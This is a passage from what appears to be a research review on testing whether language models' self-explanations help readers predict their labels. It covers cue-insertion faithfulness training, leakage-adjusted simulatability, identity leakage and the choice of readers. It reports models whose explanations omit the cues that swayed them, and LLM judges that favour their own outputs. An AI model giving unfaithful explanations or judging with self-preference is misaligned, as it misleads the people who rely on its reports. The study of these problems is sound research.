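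Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained free-text explanations instead, using Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models with 8 billion parameters each. They inserted into each question either a stray word, such as "secretly", or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They rewarded the model when its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer, or left out one that had not. Their score is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it, so 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. With inserted opinions, the score rose from near zero to 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. With stray words, it reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen.

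Cheah and colleagues caution that some of the gain may come from the model's answers shifting to fit old labels. They determined which insertions changed the answer once, before training, and did not update those labels as the model changed. Although the Llama and Qwen models were the same size, training on stray words gave only Llama some ability to report the influence of opinions (0.178).

Unlike these two studies, Hase and Potts measured whether a reader could predict the model better, using another language model as the reader. They rewarded the first model for reasoning that let the reader predict its answer to a changed question. In most of their tests, the original question contained a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and the changed question left it out. On sentence pairs, the reader at first recognised 12% of the cases in which the cue had decided the answer. After the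 first model was trained, the reader recognised 87% of them, and it wrongly said the cue had decided the answer in fewer than 3% of the other cases.

They also repeated the experiment on exam questions with the three Qwen 3 models. Their score combines the share of cue-driven answers that the reader recognises with the share of other answers that it correctly does not attribute to the cue, and a reader that attributes every answer to the cue scores zero. The smallest and largest models both scored 35% before training, and 61% and 70% respectively afterwards. Whether size seemed to matter therefore depended on the models' training. If a developer added similar training to its next release, that release could show a size effect that the previous one did not.

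Training can also make the answers themselves easier to predict. When Hase and Potts used ordinary related questions without cues, readers' predictions improved on one set of ethical questions and one set of legal questions, including for readers who saw no reasoning. An experimenter comparing a model before and after training therefore needs a new no-explanation baseline for the trained version.

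### Other differences that come with size

Even with training and precision held constant, models of different sizes will differ in task accuracy. This changes the no-explanation baseline, and a weaker model's explanations must account for more wrong labels. Doi and colleagues found little sign that a model with better labels also explains them better. When they trained the 7B model on the gold labels of the sentiment task, its accuracy rose from 73.7% to 89.6%, but the share of faithful explanations rose only from 12.0% to 12.6%. Comparing models on texts they labelled alike also avoids mistaking accuracy for explanation quality.

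Larger models may also write *longer explanations*. A longer explanation can include more facts about the text, which can help a reader whichever model wrote it, and length alone can shift scores on faithfulness tests. But longer explanations are not always better. Hase and Potts trained the same model in two ways. Reinforcement learning alone lengthened its reasoning from 137 to 187 words on average. Having the model rewrite its uninformative reasoning left the average at 133 words, and the reader then did better on unfamiliar cues (81% against about 67%). In Cheah and colleagues' experiments, explanations became shorter as they became more faithful.

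Researchers usually control for length by asking every model for explanations in the same range, such as 40 to 60 words, and counting the words. If an explanation is too long, the model should write a new one, because cutting it off may remove the decisive reason. A limit could also prevent a large model from giving a fuller explanation, so a smaller set of explanations without a limit is also worth collecting.

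That control only works if the models follow instructions, which small models tend to do less reliably. If a model lists ten words when asked for one, blanking them all out will probably change the label, and the explanation will seem faithful. Doi and colleagues noticed this problem and scored only explanations with the right number of words. Model families also differ in how well they follow instructions. Hase and Potts tried several prompts for more informative reasoning on the largest Qwen 3 model, and one that described the prediction test worked fairly well. They could not use the same prompts on gpt-oss-120b, because instructions generally left its style of reasoning unchanged. An experimenter should write one prompt that the smallest model can follow, try it on texts outside the study and then keep it fixed, because improving the prompt separately for each model would add another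 difference between them.

Many recent models reason before they answer, and some commercial products hide all or part of this reasoning. A model that has just worked through a review can summarise that work as its explanation. If the larger models in a comparison reason and the smaller ones don't, any benefit from reasoning will look like an effect of size. The evidence so far suggests that the amount of reasoning matters little. Mayne and colleagues found limited benefit from stronger reasoning, and Hase and Potts found that readers did about equally well when gpt-oss-120b reasoned more or less. Still, it is easy to switch reasoning off for every model or set the same limit on it for all of them. The setting must also be the same for the original text and the changed one. Otherwise a label may change because the model reasoned for longer, which the reader can't foresee.

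Finally, models sometimes *refuse or return unusable output*. One may decline to guess whether an employee will resign, and another may answer "mixed" when the only classes are positive and negative. Suppose a small model gives usable output for 700 of 1,000 reviews and a larger one for 980. If the small model fails mostly on long or mixed reviews, its remaining 700 are easier, and the model will look more predictable than it is. Doi and colleagues discarded explanations in the wrong format because they considered the format errors failures to follow instructions rather than evidence of unfaithfulness. That is reasonable when measuring faithfulness, but it left some of their comparisons with fewer than 50 explanations.

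When comparing model sizes, the main analysis should use only the texts for which every model gave a usable label and explanation, and the report should state how many texts each model failed to do this for. A second analysis can add the texts that have a label but no usable explanation, counting the gain on them as zero. This is closer to what users would experience, since they get no help from a missing or unusable explanation.

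### The order and form of the explanation

A model can write its reasons before it gives the label, when they can still influence it, or afterwards, when they have to justify a label already given. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth compared both kinds, along with explanations that quote influential parts of the text. Their three target models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They tested the explanations on 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages, with GPT-5 mini as the reader.

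Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised the reader's accuracy by 18.4 to 24.0 percentage points, depending on the target model, while a concise justification written afterwards raised it by 2.8 to 4.5 points. Hong and Roth identified the influential parts of a passage by altering pieces of the input and measuring how the output changed. Quoting the most influential sentence helped much more than naming the most influential word, which made almost no difference (between −1.1 and +0.6 points). Giving both the sentence and its key words added 8.1 to 8.9 points, less than the sentence alone. With DeepSeek-R1 as the reader of Llama's explanations, reasoning before the answer again helped most.

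Writing the reasons before the answer may not be what made them useful. In one example, the model writes in its reasoning that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the reader must then predict the model's answer to a question about when that office was founded. Any model that read the passage carefully could have supplied this fact, and most of the benefit from Llama's reasoning carried over to predictions about other models. The prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer but a concise justification after it, so the explanations probably differed in length as well as order.

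In their earlier study of yes-or-no questions without passages, Hong and Roth found no advantage in having models reason before answering rather than explain afterwards. With a weaker language model as the reader, reasoning first raised accuracy by 30.2 points on average, and explaining afterwards raised it by 31.5. With a stronger reader, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. The order may therefore matter mainly when the reasoning can pass on facts from a text.

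The poor result for single words may not carry over to classification either. In a film review, "worst" reveals more about the label than a single name does about the answer to a factual question. Highlighted words are also easy to keep to a fixed length and leave little room for fluent padding, but they can't express a condition such as "the low rating outweighs the praise". In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) tested plausibility rather than simulatability, by comparing words that models had picked out with words that people had marked as reasons for the same class.

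When comparing model sizes, it is best to ask for the label first and then, in the same conversation, for the explanation. The request for an explanation then can't affect the label, and the experimenter can try several forms of explanation on the same labels. However, explanations written afterwards may help readers so little that a difference between sizes is hard to detect. Asking for reasoning before the label can serve as a second condition, but it needs its own labels and its own no-explanation baseline, because the reasoning may change the label. Mayne and colleagues randomized the order. This keeps a single order from determining the overall result, but a smaller study would have too few cases of each order to compare them.

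### A specimen protocol

A modest study could use Qwen 3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Their developers publish these sizes, and none is a mixture-of-experts model. The study should use the instruction-tuned versions at 16-bit precision. Qwen later updated only some sizes, so all four Qwen models should come from the original release. Gemma 3 models don't reason before answering, and the experimenter can switch reasoning off in Qwen 3.

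Each model labels the same 200 film reviews and their changed versions several times each, answering with only the class name. For each original review, the experimenter picks one conversation in which the model gave its most frequent label for that review, and continues it by asking: "In 40 to 60 words, explain what in this review led to your label, and what change to the review would have led to a different one." The experimenter asks about changes because readers will have to predict labels for changed reviews. If a model misses the length range three times, the experimenter records a failure. This yields up to 1,400 explanations.

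Before any reader sees the explanations, the experimenter tabulates each model's accuracy, average explanation length, refusals and failures. If the 4-billion-parameter models fail on a third of the reviews, the prompt is too hard for them, and the experimenter should simplify it and collect new explanations from every model. The smallest and largest models in each family also explain 50 of the reviews with no length limit. If the larger model's explanations help readers more than the smaller model's only without the limit, the main comparison will have understated the benefit of size.

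## Keeping the answer and the model's identity out of the explanation

Suppose a model explains its label for the sports-film review by writing, "This review is negative because the reviewer gives the film only 3 stars out of 10." In forward simulation, the reader must state the model's label for that same review, and the first four words already state it. The reader would be right without reading the review, and would learn very little about how the model labels other reviews.

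Explanations that give away the answer can greatly improve readers' predictions. In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) asked five annotators to predict a model's answers to 50 commonsense questions. When the "explanation" was simply the model's answer, the annotators' accuracy rose by an average of 51.6 percentage points, though the gain varied widely (a standard deviation of 28). If a larger model names the class more often than a smaller one, its explanations would get more of this gain.

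The form of an explanation can reveal the label even after the class names and their synonyms are deleted. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* that in natural language inference, an explanation of the form "A is a B" usually goes with implication, and "A is not a B" with contradiction.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

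The best-known correction is *leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS), introduced by Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020). They estimated that explanations written by people give away the answer about 85% of the time for commonsense questions and about 97% of the time for natural language inference, so they did not treat leakage as a fault in an explanation. LAS measures the gain from leaking and non-leaking explanations separately.

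The reader in their experiments was T5-Base, a small language model that they trained to predict the target model's labels. During training, they randomly hid either the input or the explanation so that the reader learned to use both. It then predicted the label for each item three times, from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together.

The third prediction sorts the items. If the reader finds the target model's label from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking, and otherwise as non-leaking. Within each group, the experimenter computes the simulatability gain, with the input alone as the baseline. LAS is the plain average of the two results:

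LAS = (gain in the leaking group + gain in the non-leaking group) / 2

Each group counts for half of the score, however many items it contains. In an invented example, a target model explains its labels for 1,000 film reviews, and 800 of the explanations leak.

| | Leaking (800) | Non-leaking (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from the review alone | 600 (75%) | 120 (60%) | 720 (72%) |
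| Correct from the review and explanation | 800 (100%) | 100 (50%) | 900 (90%) |
| Gain in percentage points | +25 | −10 | +18 |

The ordinary simulatability gain is 18 points, but LAS is only 7.5, the average of 25 and −10. The explanations that don't give the label away mislead the reader, but the ordinary gain barely reflects this because there are so few of them. Suppose a larger model gives the label away in 960 of its 1,000 explanations, with the same gains within each group. Its ordinary gain is 23.6 points, which looks like a benefit of size, but its LAS is still 7.5.

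The correction also changed the ranking in the experiments of Hase and colleagues. One of their models answered each commonsense question first and then wrote an explanation to fit its answer. The reader predicted 92.3% of the model's answers with these explanations, and 90.1% of human answers with human explanations. After the correction, the human explanations ranked higher, with an LAS of 14.7 compared with −1.3 for the model's.

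Three of the researchers then acted as the reader on 600 items to check whether T5 was a fair substitute for a person. Their judgments of which explanations leaked correlated moderately with T5's (0.53), and the gains on individual items correlated more weakly (0.29). The researchers recovered the label from 87 of the 214 explanations where T5 had failed to. Whether an explanation leaks therefore depends on the reader, and a more capable reader would move many items from the nonleaking group to the leaking one. A study that uses LAS to compare target models needs to use the same reader for all of them.

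### Objections to the correction

LAS is unreliable when nearly all explanations leak. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) notes that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks, since the non-leaking group is then empty, and that trivial explanations can earn a high score if all but one leak. In the example above, a model that restated its label 999 times would gain about 25 points in the leaking group. If its one remaining explanation made no difference to the reader, its LAS would be about 12.5, well above the 7.5 of the model whose explanations offered reasons.

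LAS is also unstable in less extreme cases. Modern language models write fluent explanations that tend to repeat the class, so a leakage rate near the 97% found for human explanations is quite plausible. With 200 reviews and 96% leakage, the eight reviews whose explanations don't leak the class would make up half of the score. A single changed prediction among them would move LAS by more than six points, which could easily exceed a real difference between two model sizes.

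Sia and colleagues tested whether LAS detects explanations that can't be faithful, using the task of deciding whether a sentence fits a picture. They trained one explanation generator with the picture, the sentence and the label, and another with the label alone. Because the second generator had only the label, it could only produce boilerplate for that label. The boilerplate scored slightly higher on LAS than the first generator's explanations (0.068 against 0.047). The gap is small, but a score designed to discount leakage should have rated the boilerplate clearly lower.

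The two groups may also contain different kinds of input for different target models. Hase and colleagues found that one model's explanations leaked mostly on items where the reader could already guess the answer from the input, so there was little room for a gain. If a small model's explanations leak mainly on easy reviews and a large model's leak on all kinds, the gains in their leaking groups aren't comparable, even if both models explained the same reviews.

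Another difficulty is that the gain varies with the target model, even when the explanation is just that model's own label. Chan and colleagues reasoned that a label always conveys the same thing about itself, so using it as the explanation should always earn the same gain. They tested this with three sizes of T5 as target models, and with readers that had ordinary pretraining and then learned to predict the target's labels. The standard deviation of the gain across the three sizes was 16% of its average on natural language inference, and 8% and 32% on two versions of a commonsense dataset. The gain also differed by 23 to 33 percentage points between items the target model had labelled correctly and those it had labelled wrongly.

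This variation probably comes from the task prior. A reader who knows the right answer learns little from being told the model's label unless the model disagrees. The leakage correction could not have removed the variation, because explanations that consist of the label all fall in the leaking group. Comparing model sizes therefore still requires matched sets of reviews, even with LAS.

Some researchers have scored explanations against the gold label instead. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) did so because its target models' predictions often degenerated when noise was added to the inputs, and could not be simulated. This measures whether an explanation helps the reader solve the task, not whether it helps the reader predict a particular model. *REV* (2022) notes that it also does not account for leakage.

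### Testing on inputs the explanation was not written for

In Pruthi and colleagues' test, as in Hase and Bansal's, the reader studies explained examples and then predicts labels for new texts without explanations. The explanations therefore can't reveal the labels the reader has to predict. Pruthi and colleagues used language models as readers, which could study thousands of examples instead of 16.

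They checked their test with explanations designed to cheat. The target model classified IMDb reviews, and its explanations were highlighted words. The cheating explanations highlighted the first 10% of the words if the label was positive and the next 10% if it was negative. They reveal the label, so they would get a perfect score in a test that shows explanations at prediction time. In one of the new tests, a reader that had studied 1,000 reviews without explanations predicted 91.5% of the labels. It predicted 82.8% after studying the reviews with the cheating explanations and 93.9% after studying them with highlights taken from the target model's attention weights. Across the different readers, the cheating explanations did not reliably improve predictions.

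The weakness of this method is that readers have a lot to learn. Pruthi and colleagues repeated the test with 30 crowdworkers, who each studied 40 reviews with explanations and then predicted labels for 20 without. Workers who had seen attention-based explanations were right 69% of the time, and those who had seen randomly highlighted words were right 75%, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Forty examples are probably too few for people to learn how a model behaves from highlighted words, although they might learn faster from written explanations that state a rule.

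Sia and colleagues use the explanation to construct a new input. If a model labels "The dog is barking at the girl" as an implication and explains that the dog is an animal, then it should also accept "The animal is barking at the girl". The experimenter runs the model on the new sentence to check. The method needs no reader, and the label's wording doesn't affect the result. But it doesn't work for reasons that can't be turned into a word swap, such as "the praise sounds sarcastic". It also gives each model different test sentences, so it has the same drawback for comparing model sizes as follow-up questions written to suit each explanation.

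Counterfactual simulation with changed inputs fixed in advance avoids most of these problems. The reader sees the original review and the model's label for it in both phases, so an explanation that only repeats the label adds no information. This isn't true if the baseline hides the original label, as one of the baselines used by Mayne and colleagues did. A restated label might also affect readers' predictions through emphasis. For example, "This is clearly and overwhelmingly negative" could persuade readers that the label will stay the same after an edit. Experimenters can measure this effect by giving some readers a sentence that names the label without offering a reason, much like the baseline that names the class. If that sentence raises accuracy on the changed reviews, the same amount of any model's gain may be due to emphasis.

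### How an explanation reveals which model wrote it

Changing the input doesn't prevent *identity leakage*, in which the reader can tell from the explanation which model wrote it. The reader may then predict better by using their beliefs about that model, such as that it makes many mistakes, without understanding the explanation.

The most obvious way a model can reveal its identity is by name. It may begin its explanation with "As Qwen, I classified this review as negative", or mention the company that trained it. Searching for the names of models and developers will catch nearly all of these cases.

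Style is harder to remove. Classifiers trained to identify the source model can tell apart responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek with 97.1% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%. Much of the signal is in word choice. ChatGPT favoured words such as "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured phrases such as "according to" and "based on". The classifiers were still 88.9% accurate on text with the punctuation and formatting removed and the words shuffled. The figures indicate how much identifying information ordinary chat responses contain, but they don't measure how much a person would notice in a 50-word explanation.

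Some language models can use this information without any training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave five models stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 developers. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For texts from the other eight developers, the best of the five, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right developer only 35% of the time. It named the exact model for just one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

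These results suggest that identity leakage is a greater danger when comparing families than when comparing sizes within a family, since a reader may recognise the developer without knowing which of its models wrote the text. Sizes within a family could still differ in other noticeable ways, such as how often the model misreads the review. Wrong guesses also matter, because the readers in this study attributed most texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max to OpenAI's GPT, and a reader who makes that mistake will apply beliefs about GPT to Qwen.

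Readers vary greatly in how well they can tell which model wrote a text. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), a Claude model without training for the task identified which model wrote each political analysis with an F1 score of 70.4%, where chance was 20%. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored about 24%. Claude recognised its own texts most often, finding 79.1% of them but only 43.6% of Mistral's.

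Evidence about people is less direct, because the closest studies ask them to tell human writing from machine writing rather than one model from another. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news articles from 1,054 participants, who could not reliably distinguish human articles from those of any of six models. Other studies found that accuracy varied by model. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 251 participants picked out the real online discussion 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the fake one, but 56% of the time when Llama 3 70B had. *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026) reports that people judged the authorship of haiku at chance level for Gemini 2.5 (50.3%) and somewhat better for the small model Gemma-2B (61.1%). Accuracy was also close to chance for StableLM-7B, another small model, so size alone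 doesn't explain the differences.

Practice seems to help readers tell sources apart. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), expert annotators separated human from machine text with 87.6% accuracy over about 9,000 examples. A third route is for readers to learn one model's habits by seeing many of its explanations. They can do this without naming the model, for example by noticing that explanations beginning with "Overall" come from a source that calls almost everything positive.

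The last kind of leak can occur when the reader is a language model from the same family as the target. Most research on this is about quality ratings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions and placed their own too high. The bias was 1.240 on a rank-based scale when the source of each answer was hidden, and revealing the source lowered it by only 0.094. The models seem to have responded to style or habits of reasoning more than to names.

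Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style altogether by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and then rate one another's choices. The judges showed no overall preference for their own choices once the analysis controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score. The two studies' results are consistent if recognisable style sustains the bias, but the studies also differ in task and in how they controlled for quality.

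Chae and colleagues then added a label to each set of choices, either "your own selection" or "another language model". The first label produced ratings of about 4.9 out of 7 and the second about 4.5, whether or not the label was true. Real model names also have an effect. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini's preference for texts labelled as Claude's rose from 11.3% to 51.4% when the labels were false. None of these experiments measured predictions, and all the judges were models. They show that the stated source of a text can change how a language model judges it. It is reasonable to expect that a reader's trust in an explanation will also depend on its supposed author, but this remains to be tested in people.

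### How identity leakage distorts a comparison of sizes

If the reader could identify the model equally well in both phases, that knowledge would raise both scores and have little effect on the gain. It distorts the gain when only the explanation reveals the model's identity.

Suppose the reader must predict how a model will label 100 changed reviews, of which 50 are positive and 50 negative. The large model labels 95 correctly. The small model labels all the positive reviews correctly but also labels 30 of the negative ones positive, so it is right on 70 reviews and answers "positive" on 80. The reader judges every review correctly and has heard that the small model tends to answer "positive".

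Without explanations, the reader doesn't know which model they are predicting and always gives the gold label, which matches the large model on 95 reviews and the small one on 70. Suppose the reader then sees explanations that contain nothing useful about any review, but the small model's clumsy style identifies it. The reader switches to answering "positive" every time for the small model and matches it on 80 reviews, while their score for the large model stays at 95. The small model's explanations raise the reader's accuracy by 10 percentage points and the large model's don't raise it at all, although neither set explained anything.

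The error can also favour the large model. Suppose a different reader expects language models to make mistakes, and so predicts something other than the gold label on 10 reviews that the large model labelled correctly. This reader matches the model's labels on 85 reviews. When polished explanations reveal that the model is a strong one, the reader stops expecting those mistakes and matches it on 95, again a gain of 10 points from recognition alone. An experimenter therefore can't correct for identity leakage by assuming that it always favours the same model.

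Identity leakage is the part of the gain that would remain if the reader learned only which model wrote the explanation. An explanation can also give clues to a model's ability without leakage, by showing how the model handled a particular text. For example, if an explanation says that the reviewer gave 8 stars when the review says 3, the reader has good reason to expect an odd label for a similar review.

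### Remedies

Every study should remove model names from both the instructions and the explanations, which takes little effort. This isn't enough, however, because each model's writing style remains. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, most of the measured bias was present with the names hidden. That paper studied quality rankings by language models, but the same problem applies to prediction.

Readers should see the same **neutral label** for every target model. Hong and Roth's "robot" would do, although they did not test whether it hides a model's identity. When the reader is itself a language model, the experiment by Chae and colleagues gives a reason to avoid phrases such as "another language model", because a phrase that distinguishes the reader from the author can shift the reader's judgment.

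**Rewriting every explanation with a single model** has a limited effect on style. Trained classifiers still identified which of the five chat models had written a response 91.4% of the time after another language model paraphrased it, and 91.8% of the time after it was translated into Chinese. Only summarising each response in one paragraph lowered accuracy substantially, to 58.1%, still nearly three times the chance rate. Desai and colleagues similarly found that paraphrasing with AI only partly protects human authors from being identified, because clues remain in the content.

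Rewriting can also distort the measurement. A summary may drop a condition such as "unless the rating is high", which could be the only part of the explanation that helps readers predict the model. A capable rewriter may also clarify a small model's muddled sentences and so erase a real difference between model sizes. An experimenter who rewrites the explanations should still show some readers the originals, then compare how much each version improves predictions at each model size.

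**Revealing the identity in both phases** tells readers from the start which model is answering, since they may know anyway. In the illustration, a reader who knows that the small model is answering will say "positive" every time in both phases, score 80 twice and show no gain. This also matches ordinary use, where many people know which model they are using. The experimenter can also state each model's accuracy and how often it gives each label, so that readers don't have to rely on rumour. However, a model's reputation may change how seriously readers take its explanations. A description such as "a model that labels 80% of reviews positive" should have less of this effect than a brand name. The arithmetic supports revealing the identity in both phases, but the effect on simulatability scores is untested.

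Each reader can see explanations from all the models in random order, or from only one model. Mixing the models makes their habits harder to learn but contrasts in style easier to notice. A reader who sees only one model can't compare styles, but will learn that model's habits well, perhaps mainly in the second phase, after more practice. This design also makes it harder to separate differences between models from differences between readers. Mixing seems better for comparing sizes within a family, where styles are probably similar, provided that readers don't learn the correct answers as they go. This recommendation, too, is based on reasoning rather than an experiment.

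The most informative remedy is probably a control explanation that the same model wrote for a different input. Some readers see the changed review with the model's explanation of the original version, and others see it with the model's explanation of another review. Both explanations carry the model's style, but only one describes the right text. If readers are 83% accurate with the small model's matching explanations and 80% accurate with its explanations of other reviews, only 3 points can come from what it wrote about the review in question. Swapping explanations between models tests whether it matters which model wrote the explanation when the input is the same.

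A control explanation taken from another review may confuse readers if it mentions something the current review doesn't contain, such as a star rating. That could lower their score and exaggerate the value of the matching explanations. The experimenter should therefore tell readers that the explanation belongs to another review, and choose one that the model gave the same label. Even then, the comparison may underestimate what explanations contribute. If the borrowed explanation says the model always follows the star rating, readers can fairly apply that rule to the current review, as readers do in the test by Pruthi and colleagues. The difference between the two conditions is therefore best read as a cautious estimate. Pruthi and colleagues' randomly highlighted words are a similar control, but they don't carry a model's style, so the version described here remains a proposal.

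After the last prediction, experimenters can check whether their remedies worked by showing each reader a few pairs of explanations and asking whether the same model wrote both. Accuracy near 50%, over enough pairs, would mean that readers can hardly tell the models apart. If accuracy is clearly higher, experimenters can compare the gains of readers who did well on this check with the gains of those who did not. A size effect that appears only among readers who recognised the models is more likely to come from recognition than from the explanations.

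## Choosing the readers: people or language models

The specimen protocol yields up to 1,400 explanations. If three people predicted a label before and after reading each explanation, they would make 8,400 predictions, which would take 140 hours at one minute each. A language model could do the same work in an afternoon. Most recent studies, including those by Mayne and colleagues, Poché and colleagues, and Hase and Potts, therefore use language models as readers.

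Using a language model instead of people saves more money in larger studies. For *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) paid ten people $320 each for a 40-hour week to work through 1,848 prompts, or about $1.70 per prompt. Their main experiment used GPT-4 as the reader and covered 18,000 test questions under each of five conditions. At the same rate, using people would have cost about $156,000 and taken nearly 500 person-weeks.

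A language model may read differently from a person. In their forward simulation test, Hase and Bansal did not let users look back at the examples while predicting, and some users found it hard to remember what they had learned. A language model usually has every example in front of it. It may also ignore the explanation and solve the task itself, as Poché and colleagues suspected their readers did. Models also differ from one another. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), which concerns testing behavioural experiments on language models before running them with people, describes a case in which different models gave significantly different responses to the same written instructions. Only one reproduced the expected result that the wording of a choice sways economists less than laypeople.

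Differences between human and model readers could create a false effect of model size. Suppose larger models write denser explanations and put the decisive reason in the last clause. A language model will probably find that reason, but a person on their fortieth review may miss it. The larger models' explanations would then improve the model reader's predictions but not people's.

### How to run a study with people

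Researchers usually begin with a qualification test. Chen and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and admitted those who answered at least 9 of 11 test questions correctly. Mills and colleagues wrote three test questions whose explanations made the right prediction obvious. One question is about which of two groups should get a scarce vaccine. In the examples, the target model's probability of answering "yes" for the first group is 0.9 when the vaccine works "significantly" better for that group and 0.6 when it works "marginally" better. Each explanation includes this reason, so anyone who understands the task can predict the next answer.

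A test question about film reviews could pair the explanation "I label every review with fewer than five stars as negative" with a glowing review that gives three stars. The right prediction is "negative", and a reader who answers "positive" is judging the review instead of predicting the model's label.

The instructions also have to make clear that participants should predict the model's answer, not give their own. In their study of yes-or-no questions, Hong and Roth told participants to predict the "robot" and to write a short reason for each guess. The instructions gave "I think the correct answer is yes" as an example of an unhelpful reason. The experimenter can use these reasons to see who has gone back to answering the questions themselves.

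Every participant in that study had to choose yes or no and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Those who couldn't tell chose the lowest rating and said they were guessing. Hase and Bansal also required a prediction for every input. If readers could skip inputs, an explanation that applied to only a few would score too well.

Most studies ask people to predict the model's labels before and after seeing the explanations. In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, each person predicted the model's labels for up to 32 edited inputs while seeing the gold labels of the original inputs, then predicted them again with the explanations added. Because each person predicts the same items twice, differences in skill between people and in difficulty between items don't affect the comparison.

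The weakness of this design is that people may improve simply because they get a second chance to think. Those who did badly at first through bad luck will also tend to improve, with or without explanations. Hase and Bansal checked for this effect of luck and found that their largest gains came from groups that had started at about the average or above it, so luck is unlikely to explain those gains. A control group that predicts twice without seeing explanations would measure both effects directly.

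Each item also needs several readers, because with only one the experimenter can't tell a misleading explanation from a careless reader. Chen and colleagues used three. When comparing model sizes, no reader should see the same review with explanations from two target models, since the first explanation would influence the second prediction. The experimenter can divide the reviews into as many sets as there are target models, then rotate which model's explanations accompany each set from one reader to the next. Each reader then sees explanations from every model, and several readers see each explanation.

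### An early experiment on reviews and records

Hase and Bansal did not test self-explanations, but later studies followed their approach. They chose students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, paid them $15 an hour, and assigned each one at random to a task and an explanation method. They dropped two people who did poorly on a screening test and one who finished implausibly fast. Ten people took part a second time with a new task and method.

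One task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The other was to predict, from *tabular data* (records with fixed fields), whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The experimenters balanced the inputs so that the models were right on half of them, and chose the edits so that each had a 50% chance of leaving the model's label unchanged. They made sure users knew about this balance. Everyone working on the same task saw the same items.

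Four of the methods worked in different ways:

- LIME lists the features that mattered most near this input, with a weight for each.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model will very probably repeat its label.
- Prototype shows the most similar known example and the features behind the resemblance.
- Decision Boundary changes the input step by step until the label changes.

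A fifth method, Composite, combined all four. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to users' accuracy across both kinds of simulation test, and how users rated its explanations on a scale of 1 to 7. Without explanations, users correctly predicted 62.7% of the labels for reviews and 70.7% for records.

| Method | Gain on reviews | Gain on records | Rating on reviews | Rating on records |
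|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | 4.78 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | 3.85 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | 4.47 | 5.10 |

Only LIME's gain on records was statistically significant. The margins of error ran from about 9 to 13 points, so the experiment could have missed moderate benefits elsewhere. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead of by task, Prototype raised accuracy by 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation but not in forward simulation. They suggest that its explanations may help only when people see them next to the input. Both positive results need some caution, because the two groupings involve twenty comparisons and chance alone would make about one of them significant.

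Users' ratings were a poor guide to these gains. Users rated LIME highest on both tasks, but it clearly helped on only one. They rated Composite second on both, though it added almost nothing on records. For individual predictions about records, as for reviews, higher ratings were not clearly associated with greater accuracy. On records, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points.

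### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

Hong and Roth ran the same kind of test on self-explanations from modern language models, with both people and language models as readers. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B answered questions from StrategyQA and explained their answers. StrategyQA has 2,780 short yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The study is useful here for comparing the two kinds of reader. It provides little evidence about the effect of model size, because the task is not ordinary text classification and the three models aren't a series of sizes from one family.

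Readers had to predict the target model's answers to follow-up questions, which Hong and Roth made in seven ways. In three of them, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama wrote a new question freely. The other four made controlled changes:

- replacing a key term with a related one, so that a cheetah has to outrun a sports car instead of a car
- making a word such as "all" stronger or weaker
- adding facts to the question
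- changing an assumption behind it

In one example of a changed assumption, the first question is whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The follow-up is whether they could if someone altered them to match the pins' size, shape and weight.

The model readers were GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. Explanations raised their accuracy by about 0.30 and 0.15 respectively, and made both readers less likely to repeat the target model's first answer. When GPT-4 was the target and language models had written the follow-ups freely, the share of repeated answers fell by 20 to 30 percentage points in cases where the first answer was wrong.

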